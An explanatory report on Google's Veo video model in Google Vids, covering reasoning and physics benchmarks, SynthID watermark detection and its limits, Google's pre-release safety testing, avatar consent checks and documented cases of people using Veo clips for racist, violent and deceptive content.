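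To recover the motion from a generated clip, one program outlines each object, another follows 20 points on it from frame to frame, and a third estimates how far away those points are. Combined with the known position of the camera, this gives the object's path in three dimensions. The 3D path error is then:

path error = √(average squared distance from the correct position) ÷ average distance the objects should have moved

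If a ball should end up 60 centimetres from where it started, and the generated ball is always 30 centimetres from its correct position, the path error is 0.5. A perfect clip has an error of zero.

Jain and Wu took nine other measurements, including SSIM, a standard image similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in matching frames. Identical frames score 1.

| Model | 3D path error (lower is better) | Image similarity (higher is better) |
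|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 1.98 | 0.722 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.735 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.30 | 0.901 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.47 | 0.879 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.63 | 0.902 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.64 | 0.925 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.76 | 0.912 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 2.84 | 0.909 |

Of the eight models, the full Veo 3.1 ranked fourth on path error and Veo 3.1 Fast ranked fifth. The full model had the lowest error when an object rolled into a row of others, and the highest when two objects collided between ramps. With 20 examples per task, chance could explain some of that difference.

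The errors look too large to take literally. In the free-fall task, an apple that hung in the air would have a path error of about 1, because it would be off by at most roughly the distance it should have fallen. Veo 3.1 averaged 4.54, and the best model scored 3.83. Some objects may really have flown off, but mistakes in estimating depth probably add to the error. If a tracked point slips off the apple onto the wall behind it, the software can place the apple metres away.

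The ranking is more reliable than the distances. Seedance 2.0 Fast had a lower path error than each of the six models from other companies on at least 65 per cent of the examples, so its lead isn't due to a few clips with extreme errors.

### A sharp picture with the wrong motion

Models with higher image similarity tended to have larger path errors, so the two measures ranked the eight models in nearly opposite orders from best to worst. The correlation between similarity and path error was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect.

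Suppose two generated clips show an orange falling in a white kitchen. In the first, every cupboard is exactly where it should be, but the orange falls far too slowly. In the second, the orange lands at the right time and place, but the whole picture is shifted slightly to the left. The first clip gets the higher similarity score because the orange covers so little of the frame, while the second gets the lower path error.

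Much of the pattern comes from Seedance, which had the best paths but by far the lowest image similarity. Without its two versions, the correlation among the other six models falls to about 0.49. Still, image similarity isn't a reliable way to tell whether objects move correctly.

Jain and Wu also trained the open model Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips. Its path error fell from 2.64 to 2.11, while its image similarity barely changed, from 0.925 to 0.927. This suggests that developers can improve a model's physics without changing how its pictures look, though the result is slightly overstated because Jain and Wu used the same 100 examples to choose the best of several saved versions.

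A generated clip can also differ from the simulation and still be physically possible. A dropped lemon might roll left or right after it lands, and one photo and a short prompt don't determine which.

### Packing a beach bag

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains of events. Its 27 tasks involve sorting and handling objects, solving puzzles and following changes over time. The benchmark has 810 examples, but the researchers used only half of them to save money.

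In one example, the first frame shows an open beach bag, an open parasol, a full glass of lemonade, a bottle of sunscreen and a rolled-up towel. The model has to show the sunscreen and the towel going into the bag while everything else stays on the table.

An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gives each clip two scores. The first, completeness, is 1 if the clip finishes the task, 0.5 if it gets partway and 0 if it fails. The second is the clip's average score on a checklist of rules, such as keeping every object in the scene. The clip scores 1/(x + 1) on each rule, where x is the number of times it breaks that rule. The final score is the two scores multiplied together.

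Suppose a clip packs the towel and the lemonade but leaves out the sunscreen. Its completeness is 0.5. It breaks two of the seven rules once each, so its checklist score is (5 + ½ + ½) / 7, or 0.86. The final score is 0.43, or 43 out of 100.

| Model | Final score out of 100 | Complete, with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
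| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Gen-4.5 | 36.6 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.7 | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 19.1 | 1.0% |

Veo ranked seventh of nine models. It did reasonably well at sorting and arranging objects, scoring 45.9, but its score of 22.3 on changes over time was the lowest of any model, including the two open models that ranked below it overall.

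People solved 97.1 per cent of the problems, though they had an easier job because they could draw a route on the picture or describe the answer aloud instead of producing a video. Their success shows that the tasks are clear and solvable, so the models' failures don't come from impossible instructions.

The judge is a weaker part of the test. When people preferred one clip to another, Gemini's choice matched theirs 73.2 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the figure fell to 47.9 per cent. Seedance's lead over Veo is probably large enough to hold despite Gemini's errors, but the order of Sora 2, Gen-4.5 and Wan 2.7 may not be.

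### Five tries at a right answer

*V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 326 problems, with five clips per problem from each model. A model passed a problem if at least one clip was correct, a measure known as pass@5. The test graded only the last frame, where the answer, such as a finished sum or completed Sudoku, should appear. Depending on the task, either software compared that frame with the correct image or an AI model read off the answer. The pass or fail decisions agreed with human judgements about 97 per cent of the time.

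This table shows Veo's pass@5 results, in per cent, with those of the two models that beat it overall.

| Type of problem | Examples | Veo 3.1 | Hailuo-02 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Arithmetic, code, Sudoku, noughts and crosses | 26.29 | 46.86 | 72.00 |
| Space | Fitting shapes into holes, mirror images | 26.47 | 33.82 | 36.76 |
| Patterns | Sequences, analogies | 10.91 | 32.73 | 40.00 |
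| Physics | Sliding blocks, linked vessels, melting ice | 33.33 | 36.67 | 26.67 |
| Average | | 24.25 | 37.52 | 43.86 |

The physics scores are closer than they look. That category has only 30 problems, so Veo solved ten, Hailuo eleven and Sora eight.

Someone making a single clip would succeed less often than the table suggests, because a problem counted as solved if any of five clips was correct. Veo's average pass@5 was 24.25 per cent, so its success rate on one attempt was between about 5 per cent, if only one clip was correct for each solved problem, and 24 per cent, if all five were.

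Checking only the last frame also misses some failures. In early trials, Luo, Zhao and colleagues saw a mouse reach the cheese in a maze after walking through solid walls. They tried to choose tasks where mistakes along the way would show up in the last frame. VGI-Bench's checklist instead covers the whole clip.

### The claim that Veo can reason

These benchmarks followed a paper from Google DeepMind. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Veo 3 could solve many visual tasks it wasn't trained for. "Zero-shot" means the model works from an instruction alone, without extra training for the task. The tasks included outlining objects, predicting what floats, rolling a burrito and finding a way through a maze.

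The paper draws on 18,384 clips. For 62 of the tasks, the researchers made 12 clips per task and judged the results themselves. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo had the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. One good clip in 12 therefore counts as a sign of ability, but that rate is of little use to someone with ten clips a month.

The researchers measured seven other tasks more carefully. Veo 3 found a legal route within ten tries in 78 per cent of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2. Its best of ten tries at tracing the edges in a photo scored 0.77, against 0.90 for specialised software.

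It is hard to know what Veo learned from similar examples in its training data. The paper claims that nobody trained the model specifically for these tasks, but Google hasn't published the training sources, and a large video collection could easily include people solving mazes or Sudokus on screen.

A language model, rather than Veo, may have solved some of the problems. Google's developer service uses one to rewrite prompts before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that it probably supplied the Sudoku answers. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the picture alone, which makes the maze result more convincing.

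In a later experiment on prompt rewriting, *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work out the solution and put it in the prompt. With the video model (Wan 2.2) unchanged, the average score on V-ReasonBench rose from 26.65 to 44.48 per cent.

Wiedemer and colleagues also compare the frames of a clip to the written steps a chatbot uses to work through a problem. The comparison is loose, because Veo removes noise from all the frames together, not one after another. A study by He and colleagues examined partly denoised clips from four open models and found that a wrong solution became correct between one checkpoint and the next in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Later steps mostly sharpened the solution that had appeared early on. If Veo works the same way, it has little chance to correct an early mistake.

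### Mazes, chess, Sudoku and mental rotation

Other researchers soon found that Veo's abilities were uneven. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that Veo 3 handled simple, single-step changes to 3D shapes but often produced misaligned or self-intersecting structures in harder cases.

Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, gave six models 75 problems, with one clip per problem. There were 15 problems each of chess, mazes, Sudoku, mental rotation and Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle common in intelligence tests. Sora 2 solved 68 per cent, Veo 3 47 per cent and Veo 3.1 35 per cent.

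Neither version of Veo solved any of the chess problems, all of which required only one move to give checkmate. Both solved about half of the mazes, which were on 3 × 3 grids. Nearly every model failed nearly every time at mental rotation, which meant showing a structure of small cubes from another side. Veo 3 solved all the Sudokus, but these were 3 × 3 grids with one number missing, which are far easier than the usual 9 × 9 puzzles.

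Veo 3.1 solved 26 problems and Veo 3 solved 35, but this doesn't show that the newer model reasons worse. With so few problems, chance could produce that difference. Deng also used Veo 3.1 through an outside vendor, which may have changed the settings or the prompts.

Results can also depend on the version of Veo 3.1. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) used an AI judge to score how well each model obeyed the rules of a maze. In the basic mazes, Veo 3.1 Fast got 0.8, a model listed as Veo-3.1-pro got 2.5 and Sora 2 got 3.9. Viewers on Artificial Analysis rated Fast and the full model almost equally, so a cheaper version can look nearly as good but be much worse at following rules.

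These results support a narrower claim than the one in the DeepMind paper's title. Veo can sometimes solve simple visual problems from an instruction alone, and Veo 3 was much better at this than Veo 2. But Veo isn't reliable, and solving an easy puzzle is weak evidence that it can solve a harder one of the same kind.

### The comparison that put Veo first

Veo 3.1 scored highest in a benchmark that Luo, Liu and colleagues published with their prompt rewriter in September 2026. The benchmark has 380 examples in 38 tasks, from arithmetic and mazes to operating a website and showing an emotion. An AI judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, rated each clip from 1 to 5 on up to five measures. Veo 3.1 averaged 3.55, Seedance 2.0 got 3.52 and Sora 2 got 3.44.

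A gap of 0.03 is effectively a tie. But several of the researchers work for the maker of Kling, so they had no obvious reason to favour Google. Their company's model in the test, Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro, scored only 2.97.

In VGI-Bench, Seedance had beaten Veo by 19 points out of 100. The scoring explains part of that gap. The September benchmark averages its measures, so a clip that looks good and obeys the rules gets a respectable score even if it misses the goal. VGI-Bench multiplies its two scores, so a clip that misses the goal completely gets zero. The tasks must also matter, because Seedance would still lead by about 16 points if VGI-Bench averaged the two scores.

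Luo, Liu and colleagues conclude that video models are much better at rendering than at reasoning. Veo's scores only partly fit that conclusion. It got 3.54 for video quality and 3.95 for following implicit rules, such as solid objects not passing through each other. Its clips often behaved sensibly but didn't reach the right final result, for which it scored only 3.05.

### Editing an existing video

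*V2V-Bench* (Liu, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 41 tasks that involved editing a video according to an instruction. xAI's Grok Imagine averaged 0.70 out of 1, Veo 3.1 averaged 0.64 and the open model Open-Sora 2 averaged 0.58.

Veo had the best image quality and was the only model that kept the right number of frames, which it did in all 41 clips. But it preserved the original movement poorly, scoring 0.18 to Grok's 0.53. An editor who wants a dancer in a different costume would probably get a good-looking clip from Veo, but with different steps. The sample is small. Free Vids users also weren't offered this kind of editing with Veo in April, so the result is more relevant to the model than to the free release.

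### How far the scores apply to free clips

None of these researchers used Google Vids. Those who describe their access used developer services, with settings that a Vids user may not have had. For instance, Jain and Wu turned off the sound and gave Veo a list of things to avoid, such as floating objects and camera shake.

The tests also used Veo 3, the full Veo 3.1 or Fast, while free users probably had Lite. The maze results are a reason not to assume that all versions follow rules equally well.

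Automatic judges add another uncertainty. *PVBench* (2026) describes the AI judgements in existing physics tests as "coarse" and offers measurements in 46 categories instead. Several of the judges were also Google models, which could be biased towards Veo. That doesn't seem to have helped Veo much, since it came seventh in VGI-Bench under a Gemini judge.

The scores are partly out of date because free Vids accounts now have Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which RigidBench, VGI-Bench and V-ReasonBench don't include. Viewers strongly prefer its clips to Veo's, but the RigidBench results show that better-looking video doesn't necessarily have more accurate physics.

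### Making a training or explanatory video

When a video has to show the correct outcome, as in a science experiment or a safety procedure, filming the real thing is safer. Code may be a better way to make diagrams and step-by-step animations. *Code2Video-Compass* (2026) compares Seedance 2.5, which generates video directly, with 18 AI models that write programs to draw the video. On 60 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.946 for following instructions and Seedance scored 0.795. The average for the 18 models was slightly lower than Seedance's score, so the advantage of using code depends on using a strong model.

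Someone who still wants to generate a process can solve the problem first and write the steps into the prompt. A study by He and colleagues found that this helped some models, though even a full solution often didn't produce a correct clip. Wording also matters. On one set of symmetry puzzles, Wiedemer and colleagues found a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. A photo is probably a better starting image than a line drawing, because video models tend to fail more often on abstract pictures.

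One action per clip is enough. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of science videos, aimed for 15-second clips but could get only eight-second clips from Veo, so a longer explanation needs several clips that match each other.

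## Watermarks, content filters and recorded misuse

Luk wrote in July 2026 that every clip generated in Google Vids carries SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Since October, anyone has been able to check a video for the mark on a public website. Finding the mark means that AI very probably made or altered the video, but AI-generated videos can lack it because most companies' models don't use SynthID.

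Google also tries to stop Veo from producing harmful clips, but it has not always succeeded. In the summer of 2025, soon after Veo 3 came out, racist clips attributed to it drew millions of views on TikTok, and a YouTube channel posted only Veo clips of women being shot.

### How SynthID marks a video

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google has used to watermark pictures since August 2023. After a model generates a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second network later estimates whether those changes are present, without needing the unmarked original or the prompt. Because the mark is added after generation, the same system works with any model.

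Google DeepMind says the mark goes into every frame of a video, so an eight-second clip from Vids has 192 marked frames. The soundtrack has its own mark.

Google keeps the details of its networks private, but an older, simpler kind of watermark shows how software can detect changes that people can't see. Suppose a company secretly divides the 921,600 pixels of a 720p frame at random into two equal groups. It brightens one in ten pixels in the first group and darkens one in ten in the second, each by one step on the usual 256-step scale. To check a frame, it subtracts the total brightness of the second group from that of the first.

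In an unmarked frame the two totals nearly cancel out, because the picture has nothing to do with the secret grouping. Marking the frame shifts the difference by 92,160 steps. Whether that stands out depends on how much the difference varies by chance:

shift ÷ chance variation = (d × N) ÷ (σ × √N) = d × √N ÷ σ

- N is the number of pixels, 921,600, and its square root is 960.
- d is the average change per pixel, 0.1 steps.
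- σ is how much the brightness of a typical pixel varies, say 20 steps.

The result is 4.8, so the shift is almost five times the chance variation. The company might count a frame as marked when the difference is at least 3.1 times the chance variation. That rule would wrongly flag about one unmarked frame in 1,000 and miss between 4 and 5 per cent of marked ones. Combining many frames gives more pixels and a clearer answer. (Neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, which complicates the sum, and SynthID uses trained networks instead of a fixed grouping.)

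Gowal and colleagues test SynthID in a similar way. They fix the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images the detector wrongly flags, and measure how many marked images it catches. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), their main result was that a version called SynthID-O caught 99.72 per cent of marked images after worst-case edits at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 83.37 per cent for the next best method.

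Those are Google's own figures, for still images and for a version it supplies to partners. Watermarks may be easier to detect in video, because there are more frames to check, or harder, because social platforms compress video heavily.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent matters when few of the files people check carry the watermark. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded files are marked. At SynthID-O's rates, the detector would find nearly all 100 but also flag about ten of the other 9,900, so roughly one positive result in eleven would be wrong. The public detector may well have a lower false positive rate. Google describes such errors as very rare but gives no number, according to Rijo.

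Google also had to balance the mark's strength against picture quality. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see, and Gowal and colleagues used human raters to judge when it became visible. They acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. Someone could try to remove the mark from a fake, or forge one on genuine footage so that people dismiss it as AI. A detector result is therefore best treated as one piece of evidence, particularly when somebody has a motive to deceive.

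### Where people can check a clip

Google added video checks to the Gemini app in December 2025 and has since extended them to several other places.

| Where | Marks it can recognise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's own | One file at a time, up to 100 MB and 90 seconds; about ten videos a day, five minutes in total |
| Google Search and Chrome | Google's own | Images only at first; video and audio by October 2026 |
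| SynthID Detector website | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | MP4, MOV and WEBM video; daily limits; no bulk checking by software |

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists the limits for Gemini. *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, also from Google, announced the checks in Search and Chrome in May 2026. At the time, they covered only images, according to a report republished by the news site techyes. By October, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* listed video and audio too.

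Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the detector website was open to everyone. Google had tested it with journalists and researchers for more than a year. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site will soon recognise marks from Apple as well. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

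Gemini and the detector website both show which parts of a video carry the mark, and Gemini checks picture and sound separately. Google gives the example of a video with SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds but none in the visuals. This is useful for videos from Vids, where people often combine generated clips with their own footage. If a parent adds an eight-second generated cartoon to a minute of real birthday video, the mark on the cartoon doesn't mean the rest was generated.

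### Why a clean result doesn't prove a clip is real

Rijo reports that, according to Google, a check may find no SynthID watermark in an AI-generated file because the file came from a model that doesn't use SynthID or because heavy editing weakened the mark.

The first reason probably matters more. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 videos, 500 are real and 500 are AI-generated, and 200 of the AI-generated ones carry a mark the detector can read. Even a perfect detector would find no mark in 800 videos, and 300 of those would be AI-generated. Fixing this problem requires wider use of watermarks rather than a better detector.

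Someone who uploads a watermarked OpenAI video to Gemini may be told that no watermark was found, while the detector website would find it.

On its Gemini help page, Google goes too far by telling users that a missing watermark means Google AI didn't create or edit the file. Google acknowledges on the same page that the mark may be undetectable after many alterations. Very simple pictures and very small edits may also lack a readable mark.

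When Gemini finds no watermark, it may still assess the video from its visual content, but there is good reason to distrust such assessments. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos made with OpenAI's Sora. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that when the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78 to 95 per cent of the prompts.

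Evidence that a video is real has to come from somewhere else, such as a second recording of the same event from another angle. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can also help. An industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets their format. In May 2026, Google said it was adding them to videos shot on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. A valid credential from the camera is much better evidence of a real scene than a clean SynthID result.

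Credentials are easy to lose, though. They are stored as metadata, which is attached to a file rather than contained in the picture, and Gowal and colleagues note that people and software often strip it by accident. A missing credential therefore doesn't prove anything about a file's origin.

### Labels on free Vids clips

Free clips almost certainly had SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, from the start, because Google had already built it into Veo when it launched the offer. It is unclear whether they also have a visible logo or C2PA credentials. Luk mentions only SynthID, and the April help page describes neither. In May, Google said it used credentials in "a growing number" of its AI tools, which may or may not include Vids.

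Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* reported in August 2026 that people using the Gemini app and Flow, two other Google products, could switch off the visible mark on their videos. SynthID and the C2PA data stay on those files.

A clip from a Google model may not carry a Google logo. Even if Vids attaches credentials to a generated clip, they may be lost when the user cuts the clip into a longer video and exports it. SynthID is more likely to remain because it is in the frames.

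### What Google tested before release

Google has published details of its safety tests of Veo 3. Free users in April had Veo 3.1, a later model, so the results are only a guide to how that model behaves. In its technical report, Google distinguishes deliberate misuse from harmful output that the user didn't ask for. For example, the model could respond to a request for "a video of a civil conflict" with extreme gore.

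| Subject | What Google did | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safety during development | Used prompts designed to draw out violence, hate and sexual content, and had software look for violations | Safeguards "effectively reduced" violations |
| Safety before release | Had a separate team test areas including child abuse, harassment, misinformation and deepfakes | Found violations and fixed specific issues before launch |
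| Bias | Made 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all | People tended to have lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race |
| Dangerous abilities | Tried uses such as cybersecurity tutorials and viral videos to raise money | Little evidence of risk, apart from deepfakes made from images |
| Weapons | Asked for fake footage of attacks and for explanatory videos about explosives and nuclear material | Too inaccurate to be of meaningful help |

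The separate team used prompts that the developers hadn't seen, so the developers couldn't tune Veo to pass the tests. Other testers, known as red teams, looked for new ways to make the model break Google's rules. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the results before release.

Google's report gives no violation rates with or without its filters. A reduction could mean a fall from 50 violations per 100 harmful prompts to 40, or from 5 to almost none. Outsiders can tell which subjects Google tested but not how often the safeguards fail.

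Google filtered unsafe material out of the training data and used further filters in its products, though the report doesn't describe those filters. The last safeguard, SynthID, can help people identify a harmful clip after it is made, but doesn't prevent someone from making one.

Filtering video is difficult because a prompt and a video that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Google gives the example of a prompt for a picture of a pig, which would be insulting if the model responded with a video of a person from a marginalised group. Google's software therefore checked the prompt and the video together.

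Google based some of its reassurance on the model's weaknesses. It argued that Veo 3's small mistakes made its videos clearly fake, and that its tendency to use dramatic camera angles made it bad at imitating rough, low-budget footage. These are poor long-term safeguards because Google was working to remove the mistakes, and they didn't always prevent deception in 2025. Within a month of Veo 3's release, viewers mistook one of its clips for a real television report.

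Google found that Veo 3 could make "quite good" deepfakes from an image, though dedicated tools made better ones and gave more control over speech. This is relevant to Vids because animating a photo was one of the two kinds of generation Google offered free in April. Google's model card cites SynthID watermarking as a partial remedy, but a watermark does little to help a person whose friends have already seen the video.

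### Faces, voices and consent

Google has much stricter rules for personal avatars, the digital doubles that paying users can make of themselves, than for photos.

Subscribers who want a personal avatar must first record themselves. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* describes the process for the Gemini app and Flow. Vids probably uses the same process, since Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) says users verify and manage their avatar in their Google Account. The user takes a selfie, turns their head when told to, and records their voice in a quiet place. They can't wear sunglasses or a mask, and no other face may appear in the background, even in a picture.

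The head turn presumably makes it harder to pass off a photo of somebody else as a live selfie. Google may also use the recordings, with help from human reviewers, to confirm that a real person has given permission.

Users can delete the recordings at any time, and Google deletes them after three years without use. Videos already made with the avatar remain. Google doesn't use the recordings to train its generative models, except to address abuse or harm.

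At launch, Google offered personal avatars only to adults outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The avatars were on by default for organisations, but administrators could switch them off.

Google (2026) also excluded Texas and Illinois from the editing of footage that AI hadn't generated. Google gave no reason, but both states have laws on collecting biometric data such as face scans, which may explain the exclusion.

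Google's April instructions for animating a photo include none of these identity checks. The user selects an image, describes the movement and clicks a button. Google's prohibited-use policy applies to the result, and its filters may block some requests, but the instructions include no step for showing that the person in the photo agreed. Free users therefore had to decide for themselves whether animating someone else's photo was acceptable.

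### Tests with false news stories

NewsGuard has tested whether AI tools will illustrate stories known to be false. Its two tests most relevant to Veo used OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's image model Nano Banana Pro, so they don't measure Veo's failure rate.

*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Sora 2 produced realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims. Five of the 20 claims started with Russian disinformation operations. NewsGuard later tested Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025. The model illustrated all 30 on the first attempt, including one about people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona.

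Both samples are small. If the 20 claims were chosen at random, Sora 2's true rate could be between about 56 and 94 per cent. But NewsGuard chose claims already circulating, which makes the tests realistic even if the percentages are rough.

The result for Nano Banana Pro is more relevant because Google says Veo's safety rules are consistent with a framework that covers all its generative models. Google's image model illustrated all 30 false stories, so its video filters may not be much stricter. But video filters can use more information, including movement and speech, and Google could have tightened them since.

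Filters may never be very good at stopping false news, because a video often becomes false only when somebody adds a caption. A clip of a flooded street is harmless in a film about climate change but is misinformation if someone posts it as footage of last night's storm in Manila, and Veo cannot predict what the user will write. Filters are better suited to blocking content that is harmful in any context, such as graphic violence against women.

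### Veo clips on social media

The Manila example is invented, but something similar happened in Mexico City in mid-June 2025. An eight-second clip showed a television reporter in a yellow raincoat describing heavy rain while a motorcyclist fell into a water-filled pothole behind her. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) reports that many viewers took it for real news. The clip had both a SynthID watermark and a visible Veo logo in the bottom right corner.

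The logo didn't help viewers who missed it or didn't know what Veo was, but it made the fact-checkers' job easier, and other investigators have relied on it too.

*Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, published by the American media watchdog Media Matters on 1 July 2025, described TikTok videos that used racist stereotypes, many of them against Black people. Roth (2025) reported in *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok* that one had 14.2 million views. Other videos were antisemitic or attacked immigrants and Asian people.

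The evidence that Veo made these videos is stronger for some than for others. Media Matters looked for a Veo label in the corner, for usernames, captions or hashtags that mentioned Veo or AI, and for visible flaws such as gibberish text. It also noted that no clip ran longer than eight seconds, Veo's limit at the time. A Veo label is good evidence, but several models could produce a short clip with gibberish text, so some of the videos may not have been made with Veo.

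TikTok told The Verge that it had removed the accounts named in the report and had already banned many of them before publication. The Verge also found some of the videos on YouTube, where they had fewer views. Google didn't immediately respond to The Verge.

A YouTube channel called Woman Shot A.I opened on 20 June 2025 and posted 27 videos of women being shot in the head, all with the Veo logo. The videos had more than 175,000 views when a reporter asked YouTube about them, and YouTube then removed the channel, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*. Google owns both Veo and YouTube, so the videos got past its controls both when someone generated them and when someone uploaded them.

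Political fakes have also spread. AAP's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* describes an Instagram video with the Veo 3 logo that showed a crowd waving Israeli flags and apologising to Iran. Such a clip can mislead people about public opinion in another country without showing any identifiable person.

These reports show that people used Veo to make racist, violent and deceptive videos, but not what share of all Veo videos these were. They also over-represent clips with a logo, because those are the easiest to trace. If Vids clips have no visible mark, reporters would find it harder to link them to Google without a SynthID check.

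Viewers without a detector have to look for mistakes. Google suggests checking hands, teeth, shadows and lettering, but those clues become less useful as models improve. For example, the lettering in a shop window was a good test of a Veo 3 clip but is a weaker one for Gemini Omni, which Google introduced to Vids with a promise of more legible text.

The cases of misuse with known dates come from mid-2025, when Veo 3 was new and almost a year before Vids offered free clips. Free access presumably gives more people the chance to misuse such a model, but a free Vids account allows only ten clips a month, too few for someone who wants to post racist clips every day.

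### Usage figures and the April release

Google has published some very large numbers about its AI output and some smaller ones about Vids.

| Date | What Google counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Monthly users of Vids | Over 1 million |
| October 2025 | Images and video frames with SynthID | Over 10 billion |
| 20 November 2025 | Pieces of content with SynthID | Over 20 billion |
| 19 May 2026 | Images and videos with SynthID | Over 100 billion |
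| 16 July 2026 | Monthly users of Vids | Over 7 million |

Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gives the November figure, and Luk's *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids* (2026) gives the July one. Google changed what it counted between October and May, so the SynthID totals aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, the last two totals imply that Google's tools produced about 80 billion marked items in six months, or about 13 billion a month.

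Free Vids clips can only have been a tiny part of the SynthID total of 13 billion. If seven million people had each used all ten free clips in a month, they would have made 70 million, about 0.5% of that total. Even a big jump in free clips in April would not noticeably change it.

The Vids figures are more relevant, but they don't isolate the effect of the April release either. The number of monthly users rose by a factor of about seven or more in eleven months, assuming the first figure was only slightly over a million. During that time Google also opened other AI features to Gmail users, raised the maximum length of a project, released the teleprompter to everyone and gave free users avatars. The figures also don't separate people who joined to generate video from those who joined to record their screens.

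Monthly counts of free clips would be far more informative, particularly if Google separated new users from people who already had Vids. The watermark may also provide useful data. Gowal and colleagues explain that SynthID can carry a short hidden message as well as a yes-or-no signal, and that Google adapts the message to different models and uses. If the message identifies Vids, Google could estimate how many clips from the editor end up on public websites.

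Far fewer people check content than make it. By May 2026, people had used Gemini's verification feature 50 million times, and by October Google was receiving a million verification requests a day. Google's tools produced around 440 million marked items a day between November and May. Most of those items were probably harmless and needed no checking, but the gap suggests that a watermark will protect few viewers if they have to look for it themselves. Platforms could check every upload automatically, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to do much more of this in future.

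### Labelling duties at the end of 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a model and the people who use it, and requires suppliers to mark synthetic video in a way that software can detect. The SynthID watermark appears to be Google's main response to that requirement for Vids, though regulators may still disagree about whether a particular watermark is reliable enough.

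People who use AI in their work must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. A hotel that advertises with a generated video of its own beach may therefore have to say that the video is AI-generated, even if nobody appears in it. Films, satire and other obviously creative work still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The duty doesn't cover purely personal use, so a parent who sends the family a generated clip of a birthday party doesn't have to label it.

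The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The EU amended the timetable in July, and suppliers of older systems such as Veo 3.1 may have had longer to meet the marking requirement. Omni 1.2 Flash, which now makes the free clips, came out in November and is less likely to qualify for any delay.

Some countries also require a visible mark. Thurrott reports that Google doesn't let users in those countries hide the mark on videos from the Gemini app and Flow. Anyone publishing a Vids clip for a business there should check the local rules and add a visible label if the clip doesn't have one, because an invisible watermark won't meet the requirement.
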